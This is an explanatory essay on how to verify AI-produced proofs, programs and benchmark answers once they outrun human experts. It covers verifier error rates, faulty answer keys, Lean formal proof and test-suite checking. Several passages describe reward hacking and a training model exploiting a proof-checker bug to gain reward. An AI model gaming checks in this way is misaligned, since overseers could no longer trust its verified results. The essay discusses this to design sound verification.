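# What can replace expert judgement when AI output exceeds any available expert

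## How expert judgement enters training and where it runs out

Developers usually train large language models in two stages. They first train a network to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, they score its outputs and adjust the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a person, a program, a proof checker, an experiment or another model.

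The reward used to train language models has mostly come, directly or indirectly, from people who knew the right answer or could recognise it. AI systems now produce some proofs, programs and scientific claims that no available expert can fully judge. Human judgement of those outputs is missing or unreliable, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

### Three routes from judgement to reward

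The oldest way to bring expert judgement into training is through preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which requires recognising a good answer but not producing one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. The model's probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a larger gap between the numbers means a stronger expected preference for the higher-scoring answer. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that no person reads.

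Grades and rubrics assess one answer at a time. An annotator grades the answer, or an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria (the answer names the drug interaction, the answer states the maximum dose) that a language model applies. A rubric extends the expert's knowledge to more answers but adds another source of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, points out that a rubric can fail because its criteria are wrong or because the model misapplies them.

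On the remaining route, the expert does all the work in advance by writing a reference answer or a set of tests, and a program does the checking. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the common version that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy produces a group of answers to one question, the verifier marks each 1 or 0, and the training step compares each mark with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. The two passing answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the other six are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight fail, every mark equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from them. Training can also make wrong answers more likely if the verifier accepts them.

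The routes differ mainly in when they require a person's knowledge. Someone giving a preference has to recognise the better answer after the model has written it, while someone writing an answer key has to know the answer beforehand.

Early on, developers could buy much of this judgement from crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, because nearly anyone can tell which of two summaries is clearer. As models improved, lay readers could no longer spot the remaining mistakes, and developers turned to specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions, gives an idea of the scale. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote it, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, and the organisers offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract them.

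Hiring better specialists works only until the best one has been hired, and qualified people become scarce well before that point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to audit CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, but found reviewers with the right expertise for only 56. Hiring alone cannot improve on an *expert-level reward*, meaning a reward whose accuracy is no better than the judgement of the best available human experts.

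### Four ways an output can exceed its judges

Sometimes nobody knows the answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts Anthropic's August 2026 report that one of its models had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, lie on the "critical line". The previous best was about 42%. No answer key could have contained that proof, but mathematicians could still read it once it existed, and they did. Experts could therefore still judge the answer here, even though they could not have supplied it in advance.

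An output may also span more fields than one person knows well. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a short statement of scope in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science and let them run for weeks. They admit that they lack the time to sort the trustworthy results from the rest, and that they may not be competent to judge a few of the results. A panel of specialists can divide such work, but then each member vouches for only one part, and possibly nobody vouches for how the parts fit together.

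Length is a separate obstacle. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that about ten thousand agents worked on it for 88 hours and that the report ran to 166 pages. Independent mathematical review was still incomplete when they wrote later that month. A specialist could presumably follow any given page, but reviewers lack the weeks it takes to check them all.

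There may also be too many outputs for experts to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that fully reviewing what their agents produced would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. These figures somewhat overstate the reviewing problem, because only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution and some of the rise may be due to authors becoming more open about using it.

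More reviewers, or machines that do part of the reading, help when outputs are too long or too numerous for the available experts to check. They help much less when nobody knows the answer to the question, at least if the output is a bare answer with no argument to inspect.

### What the verdict is for

A developer can use a verifier's verdict to reward a model, an evaluator can use it to measure one, and a scientific community can use it to accept a result as knowledge. A verifier that is good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another.

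During training, a policy keeps shifting towards whatever the verifier accepts. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes the mechanism in systems that search for an answer through repeated attempts and checks. A verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its past verdicts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a position paper, sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less effort than producing a candidate, and it must stay reliable when a generator trains against it. The paper claims that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail the last requirement under enough pressure. It cites an experiment on a learned reward model,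 whose score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. The claim is plausible for human raters, but that experiment does not establish it.

Expert errors are easier to recover from in measurement than in training, because measurement doesn't change the model. A wrong answer key distorts the score, but people can correct the score if they discover the errors.

Accepting a result as knowledge is different again, because other people will build on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, said the problem had apparently been settled and described its evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. Here, wrongly rejecting a proof causes delay, but accepting a flawed one may invalidate every paper that relies on it.

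### What share of accepted outputs is correct

Two numbers describe how a verifier errs. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Neither tells a user how far to trust an output that has passed, because that also depends on p, the share of outputs that were correct before any checking:

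share of accepted outputs that are correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The numerator counts correct outputs that pass, and the denominator counts all outputs that pass. Suppose one attempt in a hundred at a hard problem is correct, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. Out of 10,000 attempts, 90 of the 100 correct ones pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 15% of the 585 accepted answers are correct, even though the verifier rejects 95% of wrong answers. With an FPR of 0.001, about 10 wrong answers pass, and about 90% of the accepted answers are correct.

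| p | TPR | FPR | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 8% |

Accepting every correct answer barely helps (15% becomes 17%). What matters on hard problems is the false positive rate, and the tolerable rate shrinks roughly in step with p: at one correct attempt in ten thousand, the user needs an FPR of about 0.00001 to get back to 90%. False rejections are cheaper. As *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) observes of systems that regenerate until something passes, rejecting a correct answer costs throughput and leaves the quality of the accepted answers alone. (Training is another matter, since there both rates affect how fast a policy learns.)

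Real verifiers can have error rates far outside the required range. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a language-model verifier on a standard set of mathematics problems and found 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If half the answers are correct to begin with, about 71% of the answers this verifier accepts will be correct, but if only one in a hundred is correct, that share falls to 2.5%. A rule-based checker on the same problems produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. It is much better for this purpose, but it works only because somebody had already written down the answers.

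If an answer had to pass two independent checks, each with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, only 0.25% of wrong answers would get through, and the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 15% to 77%. But independent checks are hard to get. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### The generator's advantage

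An old reason for optimism is that checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the psychology of memory, where recognising a word is easier than recalling it, and to computer science, where P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the idea on frontier mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and human annotators supplied the correct labels. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This supports the idea, but less strongly than it appears to, because a checker that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were. Beating that rate shows that a model can catch some of its own errors, but it could still miss many.

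A verifier's false positive rate also depends on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as verifiers with 15 models as generators. As the generators got stronger, verifiers accepted nearly all correct answers but rejected a much smaller share of incorrect ones. Weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and carry it through consistently, so the wrong solution reads like a right one. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers rejected by a verifier without a reference answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger.

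The formula shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose that the weak generator is right 20% of the time and the strong one 50%, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from either (all assumed figures). Checking raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 41% for the weak generator, but only from 50% to 52% for the strong one. The check then adds almost nothing, even though the accepted answers are more often correct than the weak generator's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* concludes that anyone measuring a verifier must use errors from the generator it will check. Human experts probably have a similar weakness for coherent mistakes, but these experiments tested only models as verifiers.

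### Errors in the experts' own answer keys

An answer key avoids this problem in principle, because nobody has to be persuaded by an argument. But a key is only as reliable as the experts who wrote it, and audits of keys for the hardest questions have found many errors.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. On 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350. Errors affected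 19 of the 50 hardest problems and 128 of the other 300, so they were not concentrated among the hardest.

Humanity's Last Exam has had several audits, and the wrong answers they found may be partly due to how the organisers selected questions. They tested each submission on leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Over 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. But models also fail questions whose answer key is wrong. If 5% of submissions had wrong keys and nearly all of those got through, while only about 19% of all submissions did, more than a quarter of the remaining questions would have wrong keys. The 5% is invented for illustration, but this kind of filter certainly raises the share of wrong keys. Human reviewers with graduate degrees were supposed to catch these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"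 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes per question, and the rules did not require a full accuracy check. The 29% figure comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, later ran its own check and found 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, model-generated solutions and a final round of adjudication. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain, because settling those would have needed outside authorities, unstated assumptions or expertise that the team did not have. Nearly three quarters of the questions were therefore revised or left uncertain, but not all of these had wrong answers, since the team set a conservative bar and some revisions repaired the wording or the worked solution. Still,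 a second group of experts could not say whether the question and its answer were valid for more than a quarter of an exam written by experts.

The physics questions have been checked most closely. Ansari and colleagues took the 202 that need no image and sent physicists only the 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or the key in 86 cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8. In one case the key gives −√2 where the correct value is 2 − √2. The question asks for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, so a negative answer was impossible, yet the key passed review. Nobody examined the questions that the model got "right", so 86 is probably an undercount of the faulty questions and keys.

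When two of these reviewers labelled the same question, they disagreed 28.6% of the time across four benchmarks, mostly over whether to blame the question or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in 22 of 196 cases, or about 11%. That rate doesn't undermine the overall finding, but it is too high for a verifier that can let through only one error in a thousand.

Faulty answer keys make test scores misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original physics questions but 78.7% on the 116 that survived the audit. Training on the same keys would penalise correct answers and reward only those that repeat the author's mistake. Experts repaired most of the faults, but they needed months and help from the models they were testing. In both the FrontierMath review and the physics audit, AI output showed the experts where to check, which is awkward when their job is to judge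 the AI.

Researchers have proposed six replacements for the expert's verdict:

- Formal proof: the author of an argument, human or machine, writes it as code, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference mechanically.
- Execution: a computer runs the program and compares its behaviour with what it should do.
- Experiment: a laboratory tests the claim, and the measured result decides.
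- Checkable steps: developers split a long argument or task into pieces small enough for a person or a weaker model to judge.
- Continued expert review: human specialists stay as the final judges, with AI tools to stretch their hours.
- Learning that outgrows its supervisor: developers train on imperfect expert labels and count on the model to generalise past the mistakes in them.

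## Formal proof as the judge of mathematics

Formal proof has gone furthest of these six replacements. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and nobody had read all of it. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. A day later the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems used by most Lean projects, certified the proof correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put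 his certainty at 98 or 99%.

People who build and use proof assistants see checking AI-written proofs as part of the tool's job. De Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, stresses in *Lean* that its trusted core is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), which uses AI systems to write proofs about cryptographic programs, says that Lean checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". Lean rejects a wrong proof whether it comes from a Fields medallist or a model that is usually wrong.

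The practice is older than capable AI provers. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about a proof of his own. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, recounts that Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof, with only minor corrections, "without fully understanding" it. Scholze was presumably the best available expert on his own theorem, yet the checker could settle doubts that he could not.

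### From a statement to a verdict

One theorem in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* is short enough to follow in full. A version of it reads:

```
theorem flip_and (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions a and b, if "a and b" is true (an assumption the code calls h), then so is "b and a". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "a and b" is a pair containing a proof of a and a proof of b. The code takes the pair h and returns its halves in the opposite order.

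The *kernel*, the small core of Lean that checks each inference, computes the type of this code and compares it with the statement. They match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten the swap and written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the first half would prove `a` where the statement requires `b`, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Nobody writes long proofs at this level of detail. People use tactics, which are programs that build the detailed proof for them, and the tactic `grind` proves this theorem with no further help. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, explains that users need not trust a tactic, because the kernel must check whatever it produces before the proof is accepted. The same applies to an AI prover. The code it writes may be ugly and roundabout, but the kernel checks only whether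 the finished proof proves the statement.

Most theorems need definitions before anyone can state them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's two-line statement. In this statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the "trivial" zeros, which the conjecture leaves out. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input.

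### What a reader still has to trust

A proof that compiles without errors can still be worthless. Anyone relying on it has to trust, or check, the following:

- The kernel. It is small, but it is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reported a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof appear checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.
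- The axioms. Mathlib rests on three standard ones. Nothing stops an author from declaring the Riemann Hypothesis as a fourth and then "proving" it in one line, but a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.
- The absence of placeholders. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will carry on as if the step were done. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that one such gap lets through everything built on top of it. It also warns about tactics that hand part of the checking to the compiler, because the reader then has to trust far more code.
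- The definitions. If Mathlib's zeta function were subtly wrong, Alpöge's proof would be a valid proof about some other function.
- The statement. Somebody has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the author announced, because a paper and its Lean code can differ.

Software can deal with the first three. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's library and found that its main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He used version 4.33.1, which has the bug that Trail of Bits found, so acceptance by Lean alone is not quite enough. But separately written checkers, including one in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. Two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. The communities also ran the checks on an inert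 export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. These checkers all implement Lean's logic, so they are not fully independent, but their errors are probably much less correlated than those of several language models used as judges.

People still have to check that definitions and statements express the intended mathematics. The communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. But no program can confirm that Mathlib's statement is what Riemann meant, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. Those experts had to judge a few lines and the definitions those lines depend on, instead of 17 million lines.

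The Riemann Hypothesis is a favourable case because it is short and famous, and its formal statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have written the statement to fit the proof. A new theorem with new definitions gives the experts more to read, and they have more reason to read carefully if an AI system also wrote the definitions.

### Turning the check into a reward

Developers can use the same check in training. The procedure is RLVR with Lean as the verifier:

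1. The developer gives the policy a formal statement without a proof.
2. The policy produces a group of attempts, say 64.
3. Lean compiles each attempt, and a script throws out any that contains a placeholder or an extra axiom.
4. Each attempt that passes gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
5. The training step makes the passing attempts more likely.

Formal proof has an advantage over answer keys because nobody has to know a proof beforehand, or even whether the statement is true. The developer can have the policy try to prove both the statement and its negation, and unless the axioms contradict each other, at most one of the two can pass.

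Lean's false positive rate, measured against the formal statement, is close to zero, so by the formula for accepted outputs, nearly every proof that passes is correct, even if only one attempt in ten thousand is. Lean also rejects some good proofs, including sound ideas written in faulty code and correct proofs that exceed a time limit. In the Riemann library, for example, five modules hit one checker's default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Such rejections slow training but don't train the policy to produce incorrect proofs.

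A model in training is more likely than a human author to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. A mathematician has little reason to look for one, while a model that stumbles on one is rewarded for using it and will use it again. Running a second checker on every proof that passes is a precaution that takes little compute compared with generating the attempts.

The larger difficulty is that most attempts at hard theorems fail. Suppose the policy can prove a statement one time in a thousand. A group of 64 attempts then has a 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%, chance of containing at least one proof that passes. In the remaining 94% of groups, every attempt scores 0 and the policy learns nothing. Developers therefore need huge numbers of statements at every level of difficulty, and people have not written nearly enough of them in Lean.

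### AlphaProof and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked around the shortage by training on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated variations and trained on those. Bad translations do limited harm in training, because proving a slightly different theorem still produces a valid proof to learn from.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof handled the non-geometry problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry. Jiang and colleagues report that together they earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language. The experts' contribution was small but necessary, because even a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points.

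Several groups built successors in 2025. According to Lean FRO's timeline, the company Harmonic released its prover Aristotle that October, and another company, Axiom, launched the same month with the aim of building a "quantitative super-intelligence". Research groups also published DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover, which all work in Lean. Jiang and colleagues caution against ranking such systems by their published scores, because the libraries, computing budgets and translations differ.

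Mathematicians had also begun to use provers on open problems. In October 2025, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. De Moura quotes them as saying, "We used ChatGPT to vibe code a Lean proof." To vibe code is to let a model write code from loose instructions, without reading the code closely. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and general-purpose models also produced most of the large formal proofs of 2026.

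### Autoformalisation and its price

In *autoformalisation*, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. For a whole paper, the system typically starts by writing the formal statement and any definitions that the library lacks, which a person should review. It then splits the argument into small lemmas and maps how they depend on each other. For each lemma, it writes a proof, compiles it, reads the error messages and tries again, splitting the lemma further if the proof keeps failing. It repeats this until the main theorem compiles with no placeholders left.

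A formal proof is long because Lean doesn't accept "clearly" or "by a standard argument" in place of a step. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Its author suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why so few theorems from that field have been formalized in Lean.

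For a long time, formal proof took years of human work. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes software engineers who spent a few hours at weekends proving one small piece at a time of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and has led a community effort on it since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in 11 days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Buzzard compiled the code himself.

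A mathematician helped run a 2025 summer school on formalising class field theory, a large branch of number theory. In a post reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links, the mathematician recalls that formalising the "global" half of the subject "seemed like a fantasy" at the time. Yet on 26 June 2026 Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of an Erdős counterexample, assuming nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The mathematician calls the code "sometimes horrible" but says it does contain a proof.

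Anthropic has not published a separate dollar cost for its 11-day effort, nor has OpenAI for its formalisations, but large groups of agents are expensive to run. Checking a finished proof is much cheaper. Sutherland's export of the Riemann proof is 62 gigabytes, and the fastest checker verified it in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. A university department can repeat that check even if it could never have paid for the search.

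### OpenAI's ten results

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance settles a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. They include new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain groups, and a lower bound on the size of arithmetic circuits that compute a function called the permanent.

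According to OpenAI, an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time, generated the mathematical arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and afterwards the model formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results but does not claim human authorship of the arguments. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI released the Lean files in a public repository, so outsiders can check the proofs in Lean.

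Accounts of the cost differ. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI says the tokens used to solve "these problems" cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. The natural reading is $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each. On either reading, the figure covers finding the solutions, and OpenAI does not mention the cost of the manuscripts or the Lean proofs. Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. That number matters a great deal for estimating what the next result will cost. It doesn't affect the judging of the proofs, since a kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from the first attempt or the millionth.

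### The Navier–Stokes announcement

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) describes a much more expensive effort. The official prize problem has four versions. In A and B, the task is to prove that smooth fluid motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it is to prove that the motion can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its construction, a fluid that starts at rest forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit in finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

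OpenAI set separate groups of agents to work on opposite answers. It moved more agents onto the problem after a smaller group resolved a related question about fluids without viscosity, and it passed useful ideas from one group to another. People therefore steered the search, though OpenAI credits its system with the proof. The agents on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion output tokens. They found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a rough outside estimate of several million to ten million dollars at customer prices, and perhaps one million for OpenAI itself.

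OpenAI released the 166-page written proof and the Lean code. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the independent review, still unfinished in late September, includes checking whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. The first two papers on the construction by other researchers accepted it without checking it.

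The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted the solution or offered a prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim one. In September the institute called the problem apparently settled, but in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December it refers to "claims" of a solution and says that it is following how mathematicians' understanding develops. Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, that the rules require publication in a refereed journal and then two years in which mathematicians come to accept the work. A decision before late 2028 is therefore unlikely.

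A second claim followed on 20 November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper arguing that breakdown can occur with no outside force, which is the version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Five days later, the Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. Until others can examine that certificate, they have to take part of the argument on trust, no matter how much of the rest Lean has verified.

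### What formal proof does not reach

Lean can check only what somebody can state in Lean. When the libraries lack a field's basic definitions, someone has to write them first, and this is still mostly the case for complexity theory. AI systems now write definitions quickly, so the gaps may close within a few years. But it takes an expert to see that a definition is wrong, so experts will have more to review as the libraries grow faster.

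A proof checker also does not assess a theorem's importance. The kernel's output would be the same for a valid proof of `flip_and` as for one of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a policy trained only on that output gets the same reward for either. People chose the problems in the results above. OpenAI took its September targets from the Clay list and a few other high-impact problems, and Erdős had offered prize money for his.

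A kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem is new, so establishing novelty requires a search of the literature. Jiang and colleagues call for different kinds of evidence to show that a proof is valid, that its statement captures the intended problem, and that the result is new. They cite a study of AI-assisted work on Erdős's problems that had to distinguish contributions drawing on existing literature from other kinds of progress.

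A formal proof can also establish that a theorem is true without helping people understand why. When Buckmaster and Alpöge verified their earlier fluid results in Lean, the models' English explanation was barely readable, Buckmaster told Scientific American, and the pair had to work through the steps one by one to understand them. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. He has a point, since mathematicians had accepted the theorem for decades and formalising the proof adds certainty but no new ideas. The Riemann proof does contain new ideas, but according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute says its prize rules concern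 both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it expects that reaching that understanding after Alpöge's announcement will be arduous.

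## Running the program as the judge of large codebases

Few programs come with a theorem to prove, so developers mostly find out whether a program works by running it. An *execution-based verifier* automates that check. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes merging more than a million lines of AI-written code into Bun, a tool he created for running and packaging JavaScript programs. He had read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the new version passing all of the old version's tests.

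There is a strong case for judging a program by its behaviour instead of by reading its code. Almost nobody who depends on a program has seen its source code, and if it does the right thing on every input it will ever receive, its users lose nothing by not having read it. Test results also don't depend on whether the code looks right, which can mislead human and AI reviewers. Even careful reviewers miss bugs. Sumner lists some from the old, mostly human-made Bun, in which the program used memory after releasing it or released it twice, that had got past both the developers' reviews and round-the-clock automated testing. Unread code should therefore be compared with reviewed code that still has plenty of bugs.

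### One function, tested three ways

Take a function, `dedupe`, that should remove repeats from a list and keep each item where it first appeared, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [3, 1]. Suppose a model writes this:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[i+1:]]
```

The code keeps each item where it last appeared, so it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

A unit test runs the function on one chosen input and compares the result with an answer the tester wrote down. The tests `dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]` and `dedupe([5]) == [5]` both pass, because neither input list has duplicates separated by a different item.

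In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool checks the rule on hundreds or thousands of random lists. Two obvious rules are that the output has no repeats and that it contains the same items as the input. The faulty function satisfies both rules on every list, so testing more lists would not reveal the fault. A rule that the output must begin with the same item as the input would expose the fault on [3, 1, 3], but somebody has to think of that rule.

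Differential testing feeds the same inputs to two programs and reports any disagreement. If an older `dedupe` exists, the tool will soon try an input like [0, 1, 0], for which the old function returns [0, 1] and the new one returns [1, 0]. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output or a rule for checking it. But the old program, including its bugs, then defines what counts as correct.

All three methods sample the possible inputs. If a fault affects a share q of the inputs that a tester draws at random, N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below about 0.3%, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. A server that handles a million requests a day could still get about 3,000 of them wrong. The bound holds only if real requests resemble the random ones.

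### How the Bun port worked

Sumner's team had built Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Rust's compiler rejects many of the resulting mistakes before the program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, so he is not a neutral source.

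The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at customer prices:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release the memory behind each data field.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448.
3. They worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
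4. They ran the test suite and fixed whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

At most steps, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but none of the author's reasoning.

The tests mattered most. The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they test Bun from outside and work whatever language Bun is written in. Willison (2026) points out that this gave the port a ready-made conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation has to pass. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 checks. Some tests check for memory leaks or open as many network connections as the machine allows. The Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test to achieve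 this.

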